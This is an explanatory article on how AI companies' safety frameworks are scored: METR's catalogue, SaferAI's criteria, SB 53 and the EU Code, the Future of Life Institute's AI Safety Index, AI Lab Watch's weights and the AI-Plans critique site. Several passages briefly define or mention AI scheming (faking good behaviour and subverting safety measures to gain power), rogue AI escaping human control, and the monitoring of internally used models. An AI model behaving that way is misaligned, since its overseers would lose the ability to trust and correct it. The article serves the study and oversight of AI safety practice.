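# Ranking AI companies by their safety plans: what the scores can and cannot measure

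## Company safety plans and the rankings made of them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will find, measure and limit the most severe risks from them, such as help with building a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Over the same period, researchers and campaign groups began to score these documents and the companies behind them, hoping to inform the public, steer job seekers and press companies to do better.

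### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023 and has catalogued them since. Most of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) start with a short list of risk areas. Nearly every list includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many include AI systems that automate AI research. Google DeepMind also lists harmful manipulation of people and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Meta lists only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and Cohere focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

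For each risk area a company usually names a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it will add protections or stop. The protections fall into two groups. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model without any safeguards. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, limit what users can do with a released model. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to halt release or development if the required protections are not ready. METR's count shows how far the twelve share these elements:

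| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Protections on released models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
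| Timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | none |

The count records presence, not strength. xAI gets credit for thresholds on the basis of a document that describes thresholds xAI "may utilize".

Thresholds and protections together form an if-then commitment, and OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is a fairly clear example. In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model counts as "High" risk if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI's tests put a new model above that threshold, the company must apply security controls during development and may not release the model until safeguards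 "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards for such a model must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The rule sets a definite condition, but OpenAI itself judges whether the help is meaningful and whether the safeguards are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes a stricter version. A company would first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of how well the protections work, and pause if the protections fell short. Existing frameworks rarely go that far. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy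 and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with international risk management standards and found that companies often did not explain why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

Anthropic has since divided the "then" half of its commitments in two. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, has a similar threshold for a model that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, including classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls and continual attempts to break its own safeguards. Another lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which is to make a strong argument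 that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for this threshold but does not bind itself to the industry column as a whole, because a developer that paused alone could leave the field to less careful ones. Anyone scoring the policy has to decide how much credit to give for goals that Anthropic has not bound itself to meet.

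The last component is who decides, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies give this job to different people. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether certain measures were sufficient. They shared their plans with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. OpenAI relies on an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its board provides oversight. Microsoft gives the responsibility to executive officers. Few of the five frameworks made clear whether the people responsible would have enough staff and money to do the work.

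### Alignment plans and model cards

An alignment plan is a proposal for making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. It is usually more a research idea than a company policy. For example, in debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. Such a plan does not need thresholds, a pause commitment or a responsible officer. It fails if the technique does not work, whereas a safety framework can fail even when all its techniques work, because the company sets the threshold too high or breaks its commitments.

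The two kinds of plan overlap when a framework covers loss of control over AI systems, because the framework has to name some protection against it, and that protection would largely consist of alignment methods. Stelling and colleagues found that this part of the frameworks was badly underdeveloped and that companies typically described open research directions where they should have listed measures.

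A model card, or system card, is the report a company publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and known risks. Because the card covers what the company did with that model, it is some of the best public evidence on whether the company followed its framework, which sets out what it will do with its models in general. The company writes both documents, though. A ranking that gives points for informative model cards measures something different from one based only on frameworks, and both differ from a ranking of alignment ideas, even if all three are described as rankings of "safety plans".

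### From the 2023 summit to twelve frameworks

Governments did much to bring about these documents. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and issued a list of practices it hoped they would include. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that responded. Most of the submissions described current practice across many topics, and few had the if-then structure that Anthropic had adopted that September.

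At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, which jointly brokered the agreement with South Korea, the companies also agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies by then. Four more companies signed later, for a total of twenty.

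Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. A ranking that covers only published frameworks leaves out the companies that broke their promise to publish, so even the lowest-ranked company has done something they have not.

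### What the law now requires

Some AI companies are now legally required to publish safety plans. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was enacted in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text with a justification. It must also report on each new model, summarising its risk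 assessments and how outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as that report.

A company that fails to publish, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and internal governance, but a commitment to pause is not one of them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the act requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk but sets no standard for the content. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, while a public ranking that rewards firm promises encourages it to promise more.

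The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement is the law's weak point, because the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute that fits this description. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

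States are still adding rules. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California has added two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, still treated how detailed a framework must be as an open question, among others. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would override state laws on AI-model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

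In the European Union, the duty comes from the AI Act, and companies can meet it by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025 or by other means. A signatory with models in the most advanced class must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and the Code specifies the contents in more detail than SB 53 does. For example, the company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the European Commission could begin to demand information or recall models; models already on the market have until 2027. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the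 safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

Because of these laws, a company may now have several overlapping documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. The voluntary policy calls for regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also publishes system cards. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The more ambitious document may not be the one a court would enforce, so a score depends on which one the rater reads. It also depends on the date, since METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy,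 five of them from 2026.

### The rankings

Five projects have compared this material. In October 2023, a team led from the University of Cambridge reviewed the policies released for the Bletchley summit against the British government's list of practices. AI-Plans, a website that opened in 2023, collects alignment plans and ranks them by the criticism they attract. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 to score companies on their conduct as well as their documents. SaferAI issued its first ratings of companies' risk management in October 2024, and in 2025 published the study by Stelling and colleagues, which checks twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published its AI Safety Index since December 2024, with grades from a panel of experts.

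In SaferAI's 2025 study, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. This means at least that the version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI read met more of SaferAI's criteria than Cohere's did. It is less clear that Anthropic was the safer company, because SaferAI scored the companies' written plans rather than their actions, and Anthropic has more to guard against since it builds far more capable models than Cohere.

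## Asking experts to grade the whole company

A framework shows what a company has promised, but it leaves out much of what matters for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers whether the company ran the tests it described, how its products behave, whether employees can report problems safely, and what its lobbyists ask of lawmakers. It includes several cases where a company's conduct looked worse than its written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. xAI has published a framework, but reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

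A record of published tests and useful research is also harder to fake than a policy, because it takes years to build, while a company can rewrite a policy in a few weeks. And a ranking that covers conduct can include companies that have never published a framework, as four of the nine in the Index had not.

These things have no common unit, so someone has to decide how to weigh a good test for biological risk against a bad record on whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute leaves that decision to a panel of experts, while Zach Stein-Perlman made it himself for AI Lab Watch and published his weights.

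### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, appeared in July. The Institute first chose the companies, using a leaderboard of model quality from April 2026, evidence of continued investment in advanced models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one entry. The selected companies were Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition.

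The Institute then set 37 indicators in six domains. Two of them, on major safety incidents and on military use, were new.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how far a model helps people do harm, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, protection of safeguards against retraining, incidents, military use |
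| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy on severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of the instructions given to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

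Staff at the Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from model cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. In April they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing, and five of the nine replied. They arranged the results in grading sheets that list the facts about each company side by side. The sheets also quote relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice and of American state laws, and explain the Chinese regulatory system. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, partly because they are guided more by government standards and draft laws. The Institute wanted reviewers to decide for themselves how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

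The sheet on biological and chemical risk shows what this adds to a reading of the frameworks. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. xAI reported test results for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level. Z.ai gave no details of any such test, and the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are "Not Mentioned".

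Seven volunteers graded this material. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are academics who work on machine learning and AI safety. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

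Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain. The 37 indicators organize the evidence and are not graded separately. The Institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer could treat one indicator as decisive and nearly ignore another. To keep standards consistent, the sheets define each letter in absolute terms, so in principle every company could get an A, or every company an F. In the current harms domain, for instance, an A requires no meaningful safety failures, a C allows occasional moderate ones, and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled.

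The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on the written framework together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

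### The grades of summer 2026

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
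| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic scored highest in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI was slightly ahead because it tested for a wider range of risks and used more varied outside testers. The industry scored lowest on existential safety. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for it, and they gave those companies credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

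The four indicators in the safety-frameworks domain come from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence but did not set the grades:

- Risk identification: how thoroughly a company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has yet described.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether the company has turned the level of risk it will accept into measurable thresholds that trigger particular protections.
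- Risk treatment: the protections themselves, the evidence that they work, and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance: who is responsible for each risk, who oversees them independently, and what the company discloses.

A comparison of xAI with OpenAI shows how much the grades depend on the reviewer's judgment. xAI's framework defines a catastrophic event partly by whether it causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also sets numerical limits on some test results, but does not link those limits to specific safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are mostly in words but do trigger required safeguards, although the company's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI got a C+ and xAI a D. That seems right if the point of a threshold is to trigger action, but a reviewer who cared most about measurability could have given the two closer grades.

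Anthropic got the highest grade in this domain, a B-, for having the most detailed framework, though one reviewer said its retreat from an unconditional pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments. The panel read the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

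### How much a letter can hide

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+. In summer 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the Institute evidently rounds down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7). The full 2026 report is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, giving a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

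A change of 0.03 is tiny. If three reviewers graded each domain, each company would have eighteen grades, and lowering two of them by one step, such as from C+ to C, would reduce the overall score by about 0.03. Between the two editions, the panel also gained a member and the current-harms domain gained two indicators, so OpenAI's grade could have dropped without any change at OpenAI. A single letter can also cover a much larger gap. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the letters without the scores, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeared level even though their scores differed by 0.27 points.

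Whether even 0.27 is a lot depends on how much the reviewers disagree, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Three reviewers can produce a domain score of 2.0 by each giving a C, or by giving an A, a C and an F. Another panel would probably reach much the same result in the first case, but in the second the score depends heavily on who was on the panel. Readers cannot tell which case applies, who graded which domain, or which indicators each reviewer thought important.

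The written comments suggest that reviewers treated missing evidence differently. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. These approaches could easily lead to different grades. Confidentiality may make reviewers franker, but the Institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

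Missing evidence is a problem for the whole exercise. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. The Institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. It also expects that its method undervalues safety culture, and it treats benchmark results as a floor because they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots. The Index looks well beyond the frameworks, but much of what it finds is other material that companies wrote about themselves.

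### One person's weights

Stein-Perlman had no funding or institution behind him when he launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. He listed actions he thought AI companies should take and used public information to judge how fully each company had done so. He said that a scorecard designed to attract public attention would need a credible organisation, recognised experts and criteria that were more widely accepted, and he expected somebody to make one soon. The first AI Safety Index appeared in December 2024.

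In May 2025 he replaced his scorecard with a new one, which he had rewritten from scratch. It scored seven companies in seven categories. The weight of each category reflected how important he thought it was for safety at the time, and how much the available evidence could reveal about it. The front page of AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these figures for the top three companies as of 13 July:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
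|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

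Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. "Scheming" here means an AI system faking good behaviour and subverting safety measures to gain power.

Because the weights are public, anyone can calculate how much each category adds to a company's score. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment, multiplied by the 27% weight, adds about 12 points to its total. Its safety research adds between 9 and 10, and the other five categories together add only about 6. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, extreme security and planning, so a reader who cared only about those three would swap the top two companies. If all seven categories had equal weights, the three companies would score roughly 26%, 20% and 15%, in the same order as before. Nobody can check the Index reviewers' weights this way, because each reviewer set their own in private.

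The drawback of this openness is that the site depends on one person's judgement and spare time. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so his scores don't cover any models or policies from 2026. The institute still draws on his tracking of companies' safety research.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site's front page that he endorsed the words more than the numbers, and that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), which announced the relaunch, included a similar warning. In response, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if its maker did not feel good about them. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Oliver Habryka, who had helped to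 design the site, said a table of numbers works as a kind of index, letting readers find the categories where companies differ most without going through a huge amount of prose.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to attach a score to guesswork. When others disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the discussion answered him directly. The method suggests an answer. OpenAI scored 37% for boosting safety research that July, which means Stein-Perlman judged that it had earned 37% of the credit available for the actions on his list. It does not mean that OpenAI was 37% safe, or that its research would solve 37% of the problem. Even a score of 100% would only mean that a company had done everything on the list, which Stein-Perlman said was incomplete.

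Habryka's defence works for someone who clicks through to the explanations, but a reader who sees only "27%" learns little more than that Anthropic did better than the others and far worse than Stein-Perlman wanted. One commenter on the original 2024 launch had already warned that a company could come first and still cause a catastrophe.

### What should earn points

The most detailed criticism of AI Lab Watch came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Commenting on the 2024 version, he objected that the site claimed to cover extreme risks in general but was mostly about rogue AI (systems that escape human control) and gave too little weight to other risks, such as biological ones. He thought a ranking with this focus should state it at the start, and that this one was too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on companies.

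Hendrycks also thought the points were poorly allocated. He thought work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check) was counted three times under different headings. Voluntary commitments earned many points even though companies could easily break them. The security scores seemed backwards to him, since large technology companies have had far longer than Anthropic or OpenAI to learn to protect their assets. He wanted companies to be scored on how they behave towards proposed laws, where he had seen large differences.

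Some of these demands are hard to satisfy together. Hendrycks was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, because it and the other companies had promised the White House to assess risks. He believed they were doing some of this work, but outsiders have little evidence of it beyond the promise. Stein-Perlman had the same problem with security. He agreed with another reader that Google was probably better protected than its smaller rivals, but he didn't know of a criterion based on public information that would show it.

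Stein-Perlman replied to Hendrycks that the feedback was very helpful and that he disagreed with some of the facts. The 2025 scorecard meets several of the objections. Its front page opens with Stein-Perlman's worry that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so readers know his view. Misuse has its own category, and safety research appears under one heading. The scorecard still gives scheming more weight than misuse and has no category for lobbying.

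The Index does count companies' positions on regulation, and because it covers a range of domains, it depends much less on a single threat. It still has some double counting. Signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments is an indicator under information sharing, and the sheets for the safety-frameworks domain also list Mistral's signature.

Another dispute is about models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Hendrycks complained that the 2024 scorecard penalised companies for releasing weights, which he did not think was clearly bad at the time. Another commenter looked into it and agreed. The site's deployment criteria seemed to allow a company to release weights if it had a good policy for assessing the risk, but they also gave points for measures that cannot be enforced on a downloaded model, such as checking who the users are. The commenter proposed giving credit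 for a believable plan to adopt such measures once models become powerful enough to need them.

Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed, though he doubted that fixing them would change any company's score. He also saw the appeal of giving credit for a good plan, but doing so is open to Hendrycks's complaint about points for promises. By 2025 he was asking companies, under his misuse category, to prepare safeguards for models that they offer through their own servers, "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm".

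Mistral raised a similar objection to the 2026 Index. It told Axios that the approach penalises open models such as its own, whose business users can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models help guard against it because outsiders can examine them.

This objection has some merit, because one of the 37 indicators measures whether a company stops users from disabling safeguards through further training, which a company that gives away its weights can hardly do. But the penalty is defensible for a sufficiently dangerous model, because a malicious user can also choose which controls to add, and the developer cannot recall the weights. The penalty also explains little of Mistral's last place. Mistral had published no framework, had not answered the survey and did badly on safety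 benchmarks, and reviewers found that its leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI. It could publish a framework and test results while keeping its weights open.

Axios pointed out that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Russell and Krueger have expressed theirs publicly. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page for the Index, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Some of the indicators also reflect a position. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Someone who thinks such a ban is a mistake has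 no reason to count this in a company's favour.

The panel's worries extend beyond superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), Maharaj spoke about psychosis in long-term chatbot users, and one reviewer of the 2026 edition complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and overlook deaths that are already happening. The ranking also depends little on existential safety, the domain where fears about superintelligence matter most. If the Institute dropped that domain and averaged the other five, the order would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart, might swap places.

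The reviewers' outlook could still have influenced their grades in the other domains, though it probably affects how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. Whether Anthropic deserves a C+ or a B+ depends on how dangerous one expects the next systems to be, and a panel that expected less danger might well have graded all nine companies higher.

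## Ranking plans by the criticism they attract

The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both rely on somebody's judgement of how good a company's safety work is. In 2023 Kabir Kumar, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Iknownothing, proposed AI-Plans, a website that would rank alignment plans by how much convincing criticism they had attracted, without anyone scoring the plans directly. Users would post criticisms of the plans and vote on each other's criticisms. Kumar thought that judging a plan was hard and could go wrong in many ways, and that judging a criticism might be simpler.

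This is plausible for some criticisms. Nobody knows yet whether debate between two AI systems would keep a very capable one honest, but anyone who reads a paper on debate can check a complaint that its experiments used only easy questions. Volunteers can also easily divide the work. *AI-Plans.com*, the project's funding page from January 2024, argues that writing a critique takes less effort than developing a plan, and that voting on a critique takes even less. The votes can still be wrong, however little effort they take.

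### From votes to a ranking

In *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com*, Kumar described three stages. The site would first collect up to 1,000 plans with their criticisms, then add scores, and finally pay monthly cash prizes to the highest-ranked plan and the most successful critics. The scoring had four steps:

1. A user posts a criticism of a plan.
2. Other users vote the criticism up or down. Votes count for more if they come from people whose own criticisms have scored well. Nobody can vote on their own criticism, or on the plan itself.
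3. The site adds up the scores of all the criticisms of each plan.
4. The plan with the lowest total goes to the top of the list.

An author could respond by posting a new version of the plan and quoting the criticisms they had tried to solve. Any criticism they didn't quote would automatically carry over to the new version.

Each plan would also have a bounty, inversely proportional to its criticism points. Kumar's shorter summary reverses the definition, so new plans start with a bounty of zero and critics earn the largest rewards for criticizing plans with low bounties. Both versions seem intended to draw critics to plans that have had little criticism.

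An example with made-up numbers shows why the site needed something like this. Suppose a weak plan has two criticisms with 5 points each, a total of 10. A strong plan that many more people have read has ten criticisms with 2 points each, a total of 20. Because a lower total ranks higher, the weak plan beats the strong one, even though voters found the criticisms of it much more convincing.

The bounty could fix this. Suppose critics earn a bounty of 100 divided by the plan's total for each new point they score, so that it starts at 10 on the weak plan and 5 on the strong one. Suppose also that finding another point's worth of criticism takes 2 units of effort on the weak plan, whose flaws are easy to spot, and 5 on the strong one. Critics who value a unit of bounty as much as a unit of effort will keep working on the weak plan until its total reaches 50 and the bounty has fallen to 2. They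 will leave the strong plan at 20, where the bounty just covers the effort. The strong plan now ranks higher, as it should.

Ranking plans by the criticism they attract only works if the site has plenty of critics who want the bounty. In January 2024 AI-Plans had more than 100 plans and more than 150 critiques, or roughly one and a half per plan, so a plan's position could depend on whether one or two people had commented. A score inversely proportional to criticism is also undefined for a plan with none, because the site would have to divide by zero.

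The cash prize would add to the problem, because the easiest way for a plan to have fewer recorded problems is to have fewer readers. Kumar hoped the prize would help show how hard alignment is, since anyone whose plan had fewer problems could win money and nobody had.

### Adding strengths

By January 2024 the site had changed its formula to count strengths, which users could now post alongside vulnerabilities. A plan's score was its strength points minus its vulnerability points. If the weak plan in the example has one strength with 4 points, it scores 4 − 10 = −6. The strong plan scores higher if its strengths total more than 14 points, which seems likely for a good plan with many readers. With 30 points for strengths, it scores 30 − 20 = 10.

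Under the new formula, a plan's score still depends on how many people read it as well as on its quality. If twice as many people read both plans and left twice as many critiques of the same kind, the scores would be −12 and 20. A good plan with many readers can therefore outrank a better one with few, and a bad plan can fall below a worse one that most people ignored. A plan with no critiques scores zero, which ranks it above every plan whose vulnerabilities outweigh its strengths. That may have been nearly all of them, since one later visitor to the site found only one plan with a score above zero. Ranking plans by the average score of their criticisms would remove the effect of readership, but a plan's supporters could then raise its rank by posting trivial criticisms of it.

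The formula also depends on people posting praise. Kumar later wrote in *Kabir Kumar's Shortform* that a valuable comment on LessWrong adds something new, which is easier to do by disagreeing, so clearly good posts tend to get weak criticisms or no comments. Another user replied that more than half of their own top-voted comments did not really disagree with the post. If Kumar is right and people behave the same way on AI-Plans, good plans there have too few recorded strengths.

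### Five judges and the same criticisms

AI-Plans also ran contests called Critique-a-Thons, with prizes for the best critiques. *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* (2023) gives the results of the December 2023 contest, in which five judges marked anonymised critiques of eight pieces of research. The judges were Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the AI researcher Ramana Kumar; Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT; Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who led the AI unit at the French organisation EffiSciences; and an unnamed researcher at a major AI lab. The table shows their marks out of ten for the accuracy of five critiques, except that Soares usually gave a single overall mark. A dash means the judge gave no mark.

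| Work criticised | Ramana Kumar | Park | Segerie | Unnamed judge | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training a strong model with a weaker one | 9 | – | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepMind, learning from human preferences | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepMind and Oxford, safer incentives for AI agents | 8.5 | 9 | – | – | 2 |
| Tegmark and Omohundro, provably safe AI | – | – | 8.5 | – | 0 |
| *Cyborgism*, a research agenda | – | 9.5 | 7 | – | 5 |

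Across the contest, Ramana Kumar never gave a critique less than 8 for accuracy, and Soares never gave one more than 5. The judges agreed more about which critiques were better, and nearly always put critiques of the same paper in a similar order. The clear exception was the OpenAI paper, where Soares slightly preferred a critique that the others had marked lower. But AI-Plans compares totals across plans, so its ranking also depends on how generous the voters are and which plans they happen to read.

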